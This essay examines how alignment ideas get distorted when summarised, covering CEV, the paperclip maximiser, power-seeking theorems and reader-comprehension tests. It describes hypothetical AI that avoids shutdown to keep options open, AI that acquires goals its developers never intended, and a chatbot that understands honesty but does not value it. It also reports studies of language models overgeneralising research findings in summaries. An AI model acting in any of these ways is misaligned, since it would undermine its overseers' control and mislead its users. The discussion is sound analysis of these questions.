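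In February 2025, LessWrong's wiki summary *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* still stated, without a source, that Yudkowsky had considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after its publication. The same sentence had appeared on LessWrong's older wiki, and two other texts then relied on this claim.

| Text | What Yudkowsky supposedly did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| His essay, 2004 | Called "this essay" obsolete because it mixed up "two purposes" | |
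| LessWrong's wiki | Considered "CEV" obsolete, in an essay that conflated "two definitions" | The essay became the idea |
| A copy of Wikipedia's article, March 2026 | "Described the concept as outdated" and warned against conflating it with a practical strategy | An admission about one confusion became a warning about another |
| A LessWrong comment, 2026 | "Almost immediately disavowed it" | Obsolete became rejected |

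The first change is easy to make because the essay and the idea have the same name. In the wiki's sentence, "CEV" could have meant the essay, which would fit the words "its publication". But a reader who saw the sentence on a page about the idea was unlikely to read it that way.

The comment appeared under *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment 2 What Values May an AI Learn*, a post by the LessWrong user Towards Keeperhood (2026). The post treated CEV fairly carefully, describing it as a rough target whose details nobody has worked out and whose name is often a placeholder for whatever the right goal turns out to be. The commenter wanted every mention of CEV to note that its creator had disavowed it, and added that nobody really defends it. But LessWrong's other page on CEV, which the commenter linked to as evidence, defends the idea at length.

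Other users objected. One guessed that the commenter had misunderstood Yudkowsky's advice not to try CEV first. After the wiki's sentence turned up, someone compared it with a passage from the 2004 essay and couldn't see where the part about conflating came from. The source was a few paragraphs further down in the same section, so the people correcting the mistake hadn't traced it to its source either.

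The commenter apologised, agreed that "disavowed" was probably the wrong word, and couldn't remember where the claim had come from. The commenter still had a different objection, that idealising people in different ways would give different answers. This is a much better reason to doubt CEV than its inventor's opinion of a 2004 essay.

The LessWrong wiki page, as edited on 17 April 2026, does not contain the sentence. The Wikipedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition* had cited the February 2025 version of the wiki. It put the claim in a section called "Yudkowsky's later view", although the claim comes from the original essay, which was second in the article's list of references. The section is no longer on Wikipedia.

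The main error here is copying without the source, but Yudkowsky made that error easy to make. He called his essay obsolete twice, once as a joke and once seriously, and put the real correction in the middle of a long text, under a heading about something else. A dated note at the top listing his changes would have been safer, though duller to read.

The commenter was also closer to the truth than the exchange suggests. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the account on Arbital about a problem that Thomas Cederborg had pointed out. One suggested way of settling disagreements between people's extrapolated wishes is to let them bargain and, if they fail to agree, let a person chosen at random decide everything. Suppose that 1% of people would like to put everyone else through hell, that a good future is worth +1 to each of the others, and that hell is worth −100. The random choice then gives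 the others an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand the entire future in return for not hurting anybody.

Yudkowsky accepted this as a sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV, and that it probably wasn't a good thing for ordinary humans to try anyway. An accurate short version, hardly longer than the wiki's sentence, might read "Yudkowsky still presented CEV as an ideal in 2023, but doubted that humans should try to implement it."

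### The paperclip maximiser

By 2003 Yudkowsky and Bostrom were using the example of a superintelligence that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In the popular version, a company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible and forgets to tell it when to stop, so the lesson seems to be that people should be careful what they ask for.

Yudkowsky has since said that in the scenario he meant, nobody asks the AI for paperclips. The developers try to give it some sensible goal, but the attempt goes wrong inside the system, and it ends up valuing a tiny arrangement of atoms that happens to be shaped like a paperclip. LessWrong later renamed its entry on the subject "squiggle maximizer" to avoid suggesting a paperclip factory.

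The two versions suggest different remedies. A company can fix a careless instruction by writing a better one, but even a perfect instruction doesn't help if developers can't reliably determine what an AI will come to value. Someone who takes the factory version for the whole claim will object that no sensible company would give such an order, but that objection doesn't address Yudkowsky's version.

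Yudkowsky's 2004 essay supports his memory, at least in part. He mentions an AI that covers the solar system with paperclips but doesn't explain how it came to want them. He makes the point with smiley faces instead. He writes that an AI trained to make humans smile may "acquire a utility function" (a rule that scores possible outcomes) that tiny smiley faces would satisfy. In this example, the developers wanted happy people, but the training produced a different goal.

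Bostrom's 2014 book, however, includes an AI that manages production in a factory and whose final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, so calling the factory a distortion is unfair to him. Journalists who included the factory were repeating a version published by one of the two people most closely associated with the example.

Bostrom could use a factory example because he was making a different point. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. It doesn't matter to this argument whether the AI got its goal from a foolish manager or from an accident in training. A critic who says that a superintelligence would be too clever to care about paperclips has understood the thesis and rejects it. The critic may be wrong, but clearer wording won't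 settle the disagreement.

The new name, "squiggle maximizer", avoids suggesting a paperclip factory, but it means nothing to a newcomer, whereas people remember paperclips after hearing about them once. It is probably better to keep the paperclips and add that nobody asked the AI to make them.

### Theorems about power

In 2021 Alex Turner and four colleagues published the paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and an optimal policy earns at least as much reward as any other. "Power" in the paper means, roughly, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

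In a simple example of the mathematics, an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose between three others. If each of the four outcomes is given a random reward, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that always gets the best outcome will stay on three times out of four. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would stay on 99% of the time.

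The theorems don't require the rewards to be random. For every set of rewards that makes it best to switch off, swapping the rewards around can give three sets that make it best to stay on. The theorems establish the same kind of symmetry in many larger environments where an agent can be shut down, and show that most reward functions there make it optimal to keep options open.

People later cited this as evidence that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, will tend to seek power, but they left out two conditions. The theorems were about optimal policies, which training doesn't generally produce. "Most" also counted every mathematically possible reward function, as Armstrong's "most possible goals" did, and developers don't choose theirs at random.

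Turner himself objected to these citations. He wrote the post "Reward is not the optimization target", and he doubts that a trained system will try to get as much reward as it can, let alone succeed. He has said he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so that it would stop misleading people into thinking optimal policies are a good guide to what training produces.

The title did contain both "optimal" and "tend to". But an outsider will probably take "optimal" to mean "very good", which makes the theorem sound more relevant as AI improves. The paper's abstract also opens with the speculation that intelligent reinforcement learning agents would seek power, and presents the theorems as a way to clarify that debate. This gave readers a reason to connect the theorems with such agents.

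Dropping a condition doesn't automatically make the conclusion false. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, one of his co-authors on the first paper, showed that the result also holds for many non-optimal ways of making decisions, as long as they are "retargetable", meaning that someone can redirect them towards different outcomes by changing their settings. Somebody would still have to show that training for real AI systems is retargetable in the right way. Until then, a fair one-sentence version of the first paper is that, for most possible goals, an ideal agent in a simple mathematical model does better by keeping its options open.

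### Failing to understand, or failing to care?

In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that MIRI's staff should admit a mistake. He wrote that they had once seen specifying human values in a form a machine could use as a major difficulty. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could judge everyday moral questions about as sensibly as most people. If developers could consult a model like that, he argued, part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected.

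Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger answered that they had never predicted a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Bensinger had titled a 2013 post *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care*, and Armstrong had written in his summary the following year that an AI might understand what people meant and still not act on it.

Barnett had foreseen this reply and said explicitly that he wasn't accusing MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values. He claimed that MIRI had expected people to have great trouble obtaining a usable description of their values, regardless of what the AI knew. So each side thought the other had distorted its position.

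The dispute is nearly as old as the CEV essay. Hibbard, who had proposed basing an AI's values on expressions of human happiness, complained in 2005 that the smiley-face example assumed a superintelligence that was worse than ordinary people at recognising emotions and couldn't tell humans from dolls and drawings. He also found it inconsistent that the AI in Yudkowsky's proposal could apparently recognise human screams. The two examples are consistent if both AIs recognise emotions well but only one has a goal that depends on people's real feelings.

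The essay mostly supports that second reading. Yudkowsky wrote about the utility function an AI might acquire, not about what it might fail to notice. He also assumed that an AI could learn to understand people well enough to predict what they would want after years of reflection.

Other early texts are less clear. In a 2007 essay about wishes, Yudkowsky imagined a mindless device that makes requested events happen. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to get her far away from the building, and a gas explosion throws her body out. His point is that a wish leaves out almost everything the wisher cares about. This looks a lot like the problem Barnett described, since a model that could judge outcomes as people do would be very useful to the wisher. Yudkowsky later added a note to the essay complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a prediction that machines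 wouldn't understand human values. He pointed out that the device isn't an AI.

Whoever is right about the history, an AI can understand a value without caring about it. Towards Keeperhood illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot that has a model to predict how users will respond and a critic to score possible replies. The model represents both what is true and what the user believes, so the chatbot has the knowledge it needs to be honest. But the critic learns from human ratings. Mistaken ratings favour answers that match what the user believes, as they did for the reporter in the diamond vault, so the finished chatbot knows what honesty is but doesn't value it.

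A commenter on the post added that there is less reason to expect a critic to learn human concepts than a model, because a critic only has to match the rewards, while a model has to match the world. Another pointed out that developers now use models to judge other models' behaviour against written standards. This partly supports Barnett, because a system that understands human values can at least help people reward the right behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the system being trained will adopt those values.

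MIRI has the stronger argument on the narrow question, and "they said AI would never understand us" is a poor summary of what its staff wrote. Barnett still has a fair point that MIRI's staff described the complexity of human values as a large part of the difficulty, and that progress on any part of it deserves some credit. The wording on both sides made the quarrel more likely. To "learn human values" can mean to find out what they are or to come to hold them, and to "get" them is just as ambiguous. Writers should use "understand" for the first meaning and "adopt" for the second.

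## Testing whether readers have understood

Choosing between "understand" and "adopt" helps only if readers notice the difference. A reader test can measure whether people liked the text, whether it changed their minds, or whether they can restate the idea correctly. Most tests of writing about AI risk have measured liking or persuasion, neither of which shows that readers understood the text.

Gates and Burns asked researchers to rate eight introductions but not to explain any of them. Readers can like a text without being persuaded by it. The experts Field surveyed generally rated their safety readings favourably, but gave nearly the same opinions afterwards as before. People can also follow an argument without accepting it. After Scott Alexander's 2016 experiment, one reader praised an essay's style and thought it developed its argument coherently, but wasn't convinced.

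### An experiment on blog readers

Alexander was writing his own essay about AI risk and wanted to know whether an existing one worked better. In *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), he invited readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read an essay and answer some questions. He especially wanted people who knew nothing about the subject or thought it was stupid. Participants didn't have to finish the essay, because he considered holding their attention part of persuading them.

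The last digit of each volunteer's date of birth decided which essay they read:

- 0 or 1: a popular article from the blog Wait But Why
- 2 or 3: a draft of Alexander's own questions and answers about superintelligence
- 4 or 5: a much shorter and more academic essay by Lyle Cantor
- 6 or 7: an essay on extinction risk by Michael Cohen
- 8 or 9: an essay by Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation

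Carroll's essay, which has nothing to do with AI risk, served as the control. Alexander posted all five essays on his own site without their authors' names, and 67% of readers had no idea who had written theirs, while only about 10% were fairly sure. He reports in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) that 70% finished their essay and another 22% read at least half.

The first survey had 3,627 participants. About half answered the questions before and after reading. The others answered only afterwards, so they had no earlier answer to raise. Alexander chose his main question in advance: "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" On a scale from 1 to 10, the average answer rose by 0.5. The four essays on AI risk all did better than the control, but the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance.

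He also asked about separate steps in the argument.

| How likely is it that... (1 to 10) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it will do so within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

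This is more useful to a writer than the overall score because it shows which steps readers doubt. Readers were least convinced that human-level AI would arrive this century and that it would then improve within a year. Alexander found this encouraging, since the argument doesn't strictly depend on either claim.

A month later, 2,347 people answered again. The average had fallen by about 0.2, and Alexander estimates that roughly two-thirds of the effect remained. All four groups were still more concerned than the control group.

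### What the half-point can't show

The participants liked Alexander's writing, and he asked the questions himself. One commenter suspected that some had raised their answers out of politeness, and wondered whether a less popular blogger would get the same result. About 60% already knew the subject fairly well and only about 2% had never heard of the debate, so the experiment provides little evidence about newcomers. The follow-up is also less certain than it looks, because the 35% of participants who didn't return may have been less persuaded.

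Another commenter noticed that four very different essays had worked about equally well. Perhaps just thinking about AI risk had affected readers, and the arguments hardly mattered. Carroll's essay couldn't test this because it didn't mention AI risk, but a fifth group given a neutral description of the debate could have.

A third commenter calculated that 62% to 64% of the people who read each AI essay became more concerned, compared with 50% of the control group, who read an essay about simulations. The control group's figure is hard to believe. About half of all participants had given no earlier answer, and a spreadsheet that treats blanks as zero would count all of them as more concerned. The calculation may have made this error, in which case only the difference between the groups is informative.

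How much readers liked an essay seems to have had little to do with whether it persuaded them. In the comments, people called Cantor's essay boring, and one had stopped reading at the second paragraph. Someone else thought the Wait But Why article was the worst of all, including the control. Both essays still raised readers' concern roughly as much as the others did.

Alexander didn't test comprehension, which makes his numbers hard to interpret. One participant struggled with the questions because a machine that would turn the universe into paperclips didn't seem intelligent at all. Another reader explained that "intelligence" here meant the ability to solve problems. If participants used the word in different senses, the same answer on the scale could reflect different beliefs.

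### Newer experiments on messages about AI risk

Researchers have since run larger experiments, but none had comprehension of the message as its main outcome. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Campaigners can reasonably act on this result, but it is of little use to someone who has to explain alignment, because a message about jobs can come first in such a test without making any claim about alignment.

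The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show their reactions to messages. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one sequence worked with all four groups. It starts with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then covers the hacking of Hugging Face, and then future catastrophes. A dial can show that people approved of a sentence, but not whether they understood it as the speaker meant it.

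*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* bases the claim in its title on three experiments with 10,800 participants. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting the data. The finding answers some critics' worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. It is useful for a campaign, but it concerns what people worry about rather than what they understand.

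*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey that 89 people completed both before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing it was important. But people who attend such an event probably aren't typical, and an estimate of 70% doesn't show which argument someone has in mind.

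Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They asked what participants knew about AI and automation and what they believed about the economic effects. But someone can know many facts about AI and automation and still misunderstand an explanation of alignment.

A writer testing a summary could also give a few people the full original. If they can't answer the questions either, the questions are probably at fault. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a similar check. Its participants answered questions before and after reading packets that described AI in more or less human terms. The researchers added a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks to confirm that one reading session could shift opinions at all.

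Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, measured comprehension separately from how easy a text felt. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either an original or a simplified text from a set of 31, on subjects including law and medicine. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the content and rated how easy the task was. The simplified texts scored 0.33 points higher for ease on a five-point scale, but ease ratings alone could not have shown whether people had learned anything.

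The research group AI Impacts surveyed about 570 people, and PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* reports that arguments without counterarguments raised their estimate of AI risk by an average of 1.3%. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons also affected the results. PulseAugur's account is a language model's summary, and it doesn't make clear whether 1.3% means percentage points or a proportion of the original estimate. An estimate of 10% would rise to 11.3% in the first case and 10.13% in the second.

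### Exaggeration before the news

People who read only a summary depend on whoever wrote it, and there is much better evidence on where summaries go wrong in health research than in alignment. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories, looking for claims that went further than the papers did.

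| What went further than the paper | Press releases | News, if the release exaggerated | News, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A conclusion about humans from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The comparison suggests that organisations should check their own summaries before they blame journalists, although it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. The Royal Aeronautical Society's account of the drone story also shows the need for such checks.

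Exaggerated press releases didn't get significantly more coverage. Among releases with causal claims, 69% of those with a caveat made the news, compared with 51% of those without one. The numbers were small, so this isn't good evidence that caveats attract journalists, but it gives little reason to think they put journalists off.

Research on overstated causal claims may have made them less common in press releases. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports such claims in 28% of releases in 2014 and 13% in 2015, after an earlier study of the problem came out. The researchers warn that the fall could be natural variation, and the news itself didn't improve significantly.

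### Summaries by language models

Many people now ask a language model what a paper found. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped a quantity ("many patients" became "patients"), turned a past result into a present fact, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that a drug "was superior to placebo" for certain young people with diabetes over 26 weeks, but one model's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option".

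For 100 medical abstracts, Peters and Chin-Yee also tested what happened when they told the models to avoid inaccuracies.

| Text | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking the models for accuracy made most of them worse. A broad conclusion can still be true, but a reader who asked for a summary would assume the researchers had drawn it.

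Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with experts who summarise papers for doctors. Their abstract describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, but the figure behind this, 4.85, is a ratio of odds. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, their odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23 for the models, or a share of about 76%, which is less than twice the experts' share. Anyone who summarised the paper from its abstract would therefore exaggerate the difference.

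In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections. A model that can read only the abstract is likely to repeat the stronger claim.

The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old, and newer ones do better on some tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers about cancer research papers. But both left out information, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more than the smaller models in the test. The questions were also specific, which gives a model less freedom than a request for a summary.

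*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with those by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human judges ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude were more coherent. A reader who notices that a summary is coherent still can't check whether it is faithful without seeing the original.

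By late 2026, models could often detect errors that they still made. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six current systems whether anyone had studied certain open research questions. GPT-6-Astra was right 98% of the time when it had to answer yes or no, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made clear that the question was open. In 43 cases, a model's answer treated a cited paper as almost settling the question. This was wrong in 34 cases, and the same models caught 31 of those errors when they checked the papers separately.

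Zyskind studied answers about earlier research rather than summaries of a single text, but the remedy probably applies to summaries too. Asking a model whether a whole summary is accurate is a weak check. Giving it the full original and asking about one claim at a time is better.

### Which hedge to use

Laypeople can take an accurate sentence to apply more widely than its writer does. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate, on a five-point scale, how widely research findings applied. For unqualified sentences such as "Statins reduce the risk...", psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower, while ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 points higher.

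When asked how to report a solid result from one study, 64% of human participants chose "This study suggests that...", and only 6% wanted no qualification. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time. Many people disliked "might", and one objected that nobody needs a study to know something might be true.

The same objection applies to "AI might seek power", because readers can't tell from "might" why the claim is limited. If they read "In a simple mathematical model, an ideal agent usually did better by keeping its options open", they can see that the claim is limited because it comes from a simple model of an ideal agent.

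### A procedure for testing a draft

Suppose a writer wants to test this short account of the theorems about power by Turner and his colleagues:

> Researchers have proved that, for most possible goals, an ideal agent in a simple mathematical model does better by keeping its options open. Developers don't pick goals at random, and training doesn't generally produce ideal agents. So the theorem doesn't show that real AI systems will seek power.

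The original author should check the draft first, because an author can catch mistakes that nobody else would notice. But approval isn't enough. Sumner and colleagues point out that universities rarely issue a press release without the scientists' approval, so scientists must have approved many of the exaggerated ones. Authors are also prone to the illusion of transparency. The writer can make the check stricter by asking the author to fill in a claim list for the draft instead of asking whether it is all right.

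Next, a newcomer reads the draft, puts it away, and explains the idea to someone else. The newcomer then can't hide a misunderstanding by repeating the draft's phrases. The tester should let the newcomer finish before asking questions, since a question such as "What kind of agent is it about?" reveals that the kind of agent matters.

A language model is a poor substitute for a newcomer, because its training data may already include the idea. When Zyskind removed a closely related paper from the material supplied to the models, some answers still named it, and it seemed to influence them. A model could fill a gap in a draft in the same way, and the writer would not discover the gap.

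After that, a sceptic and a supporter of the general worry about AI answer the same questions. One should be about the text: "Does the theorem show that today's AI systems will seek power?" Both should answer no. Another should be about their own opinion: "Do you think future AI systems will seek power?" They can disagree about this, but if they disagree about what the text claims, the wording needs work.

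### The ideological Turing test

In a harder version, the sceptic and the supporter each write the other's case. This is an ideological Turing test, which Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. According to EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test*, it tests whether people can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as those who hold it.

During the 2022 contest for arguments about AI safety, one LessWrong user suggested judging entries with a multiple-choice test of whether readers could answer as someone worried about AI would. The user thought this would reward entries that conveyed the reasoning, while a test of persuasion would reward anything that persuaded people. But some readers would give up before they had learned enough to answer. For very short texts, the user suggested measuring whether people went on to read more.

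Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned the idea into an experiment in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 600 people from opposite sides of arguments about Brexit, veganism and Covid vaccines. Each wrote three reasons for their own side and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with these reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the view rated it at least as highly as the average genuine reason.

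By this standard, 54% of the imitations passed on vaccines, about 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. People who said they often read about the subject were no more likely to pass. When imitations had to earn an outright "agree" instead of being compared with genuine reasons, only 32% of the vegans' attempts passed, because non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons that other non-vegans had given. A writer testing a draft should likewise collect a few answers from real supporters before judging how well a sceptic has imitated them.

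In a similar test, 746 Democrats and Republicans each saw 16 political statements and earned a bonus for spotting the fakes. The paper's title states the result: *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*.

A vague answer about alignment can pass this test. Nearly every supporter would agree with "A very powerful AI could be dangerous", even though it leaves out every step of the argument. So the writer still has to compare the answer with the claim list.

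### Scoring a restatement

Suppose a newcomer reads the account of the theorem and explains it like this: "Somebody proved that AI will usually try to get power, because having more options helps with nearly any goal. It was only in a maths model, though." This restatement and its scores are invented. Each claim in the account earns 1 point if the newcomer kept it, 0.5 if they kept only part of its meaning, and 0 if they dropped or contradicted it.

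| Claim in the text | In the restatement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have proved this | Kept | 1 |
| It holds in a simple mathematical model | Kept | 1 |
| It is about ideal agents, which training doesn't generally produce | Dropped: "AI" | 0 |
| It covers most possible goals, and developers don't pick theirs at random | Changed: "nearly any goal" | 0.5 |
| Keeping options open helps with those goals | Kept | 1 |
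| It doesn't show that real AI systems will seek power | Contradicted: "AI will usually try to get power" | 0 |

The total is 3.5 out of 6, or 58%, but an official who heard this version would believe that mathematicians had proved AI will seek power. The writer should therefore decide before the test which claims readers must retain. Here, those would be the claims about ideal agents and real AI systems. If any of them is missing, the writer should revise the draft, whatever the total.

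Two people should score the restatement separately, because deciding what counts as "changed" takes judgement. Sumner and colleagues had a second person code about a quarter of their material, and the two coders agreed 91% of the time.

The table also shows that the newcomer remembered the condition in the same sentence as the result but forgot the one that came afterwards, so a better draft might begin: "In a simple mathematical model, an ideal agent, unlike the AI systems that people actually train, does better for most possible goals by keeping its options open."

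The next test needs new readers, since the first newcomer now knows the answer. Five readers are enough to find the common mistakes. If a third of readers would misunderstand a sentence in the same way, the chance that at least one of the five will do so is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. For a mistake that one reader in ten would make, the chance is only 41%, so a text that many thousands of people will read is worth testing on more than five.
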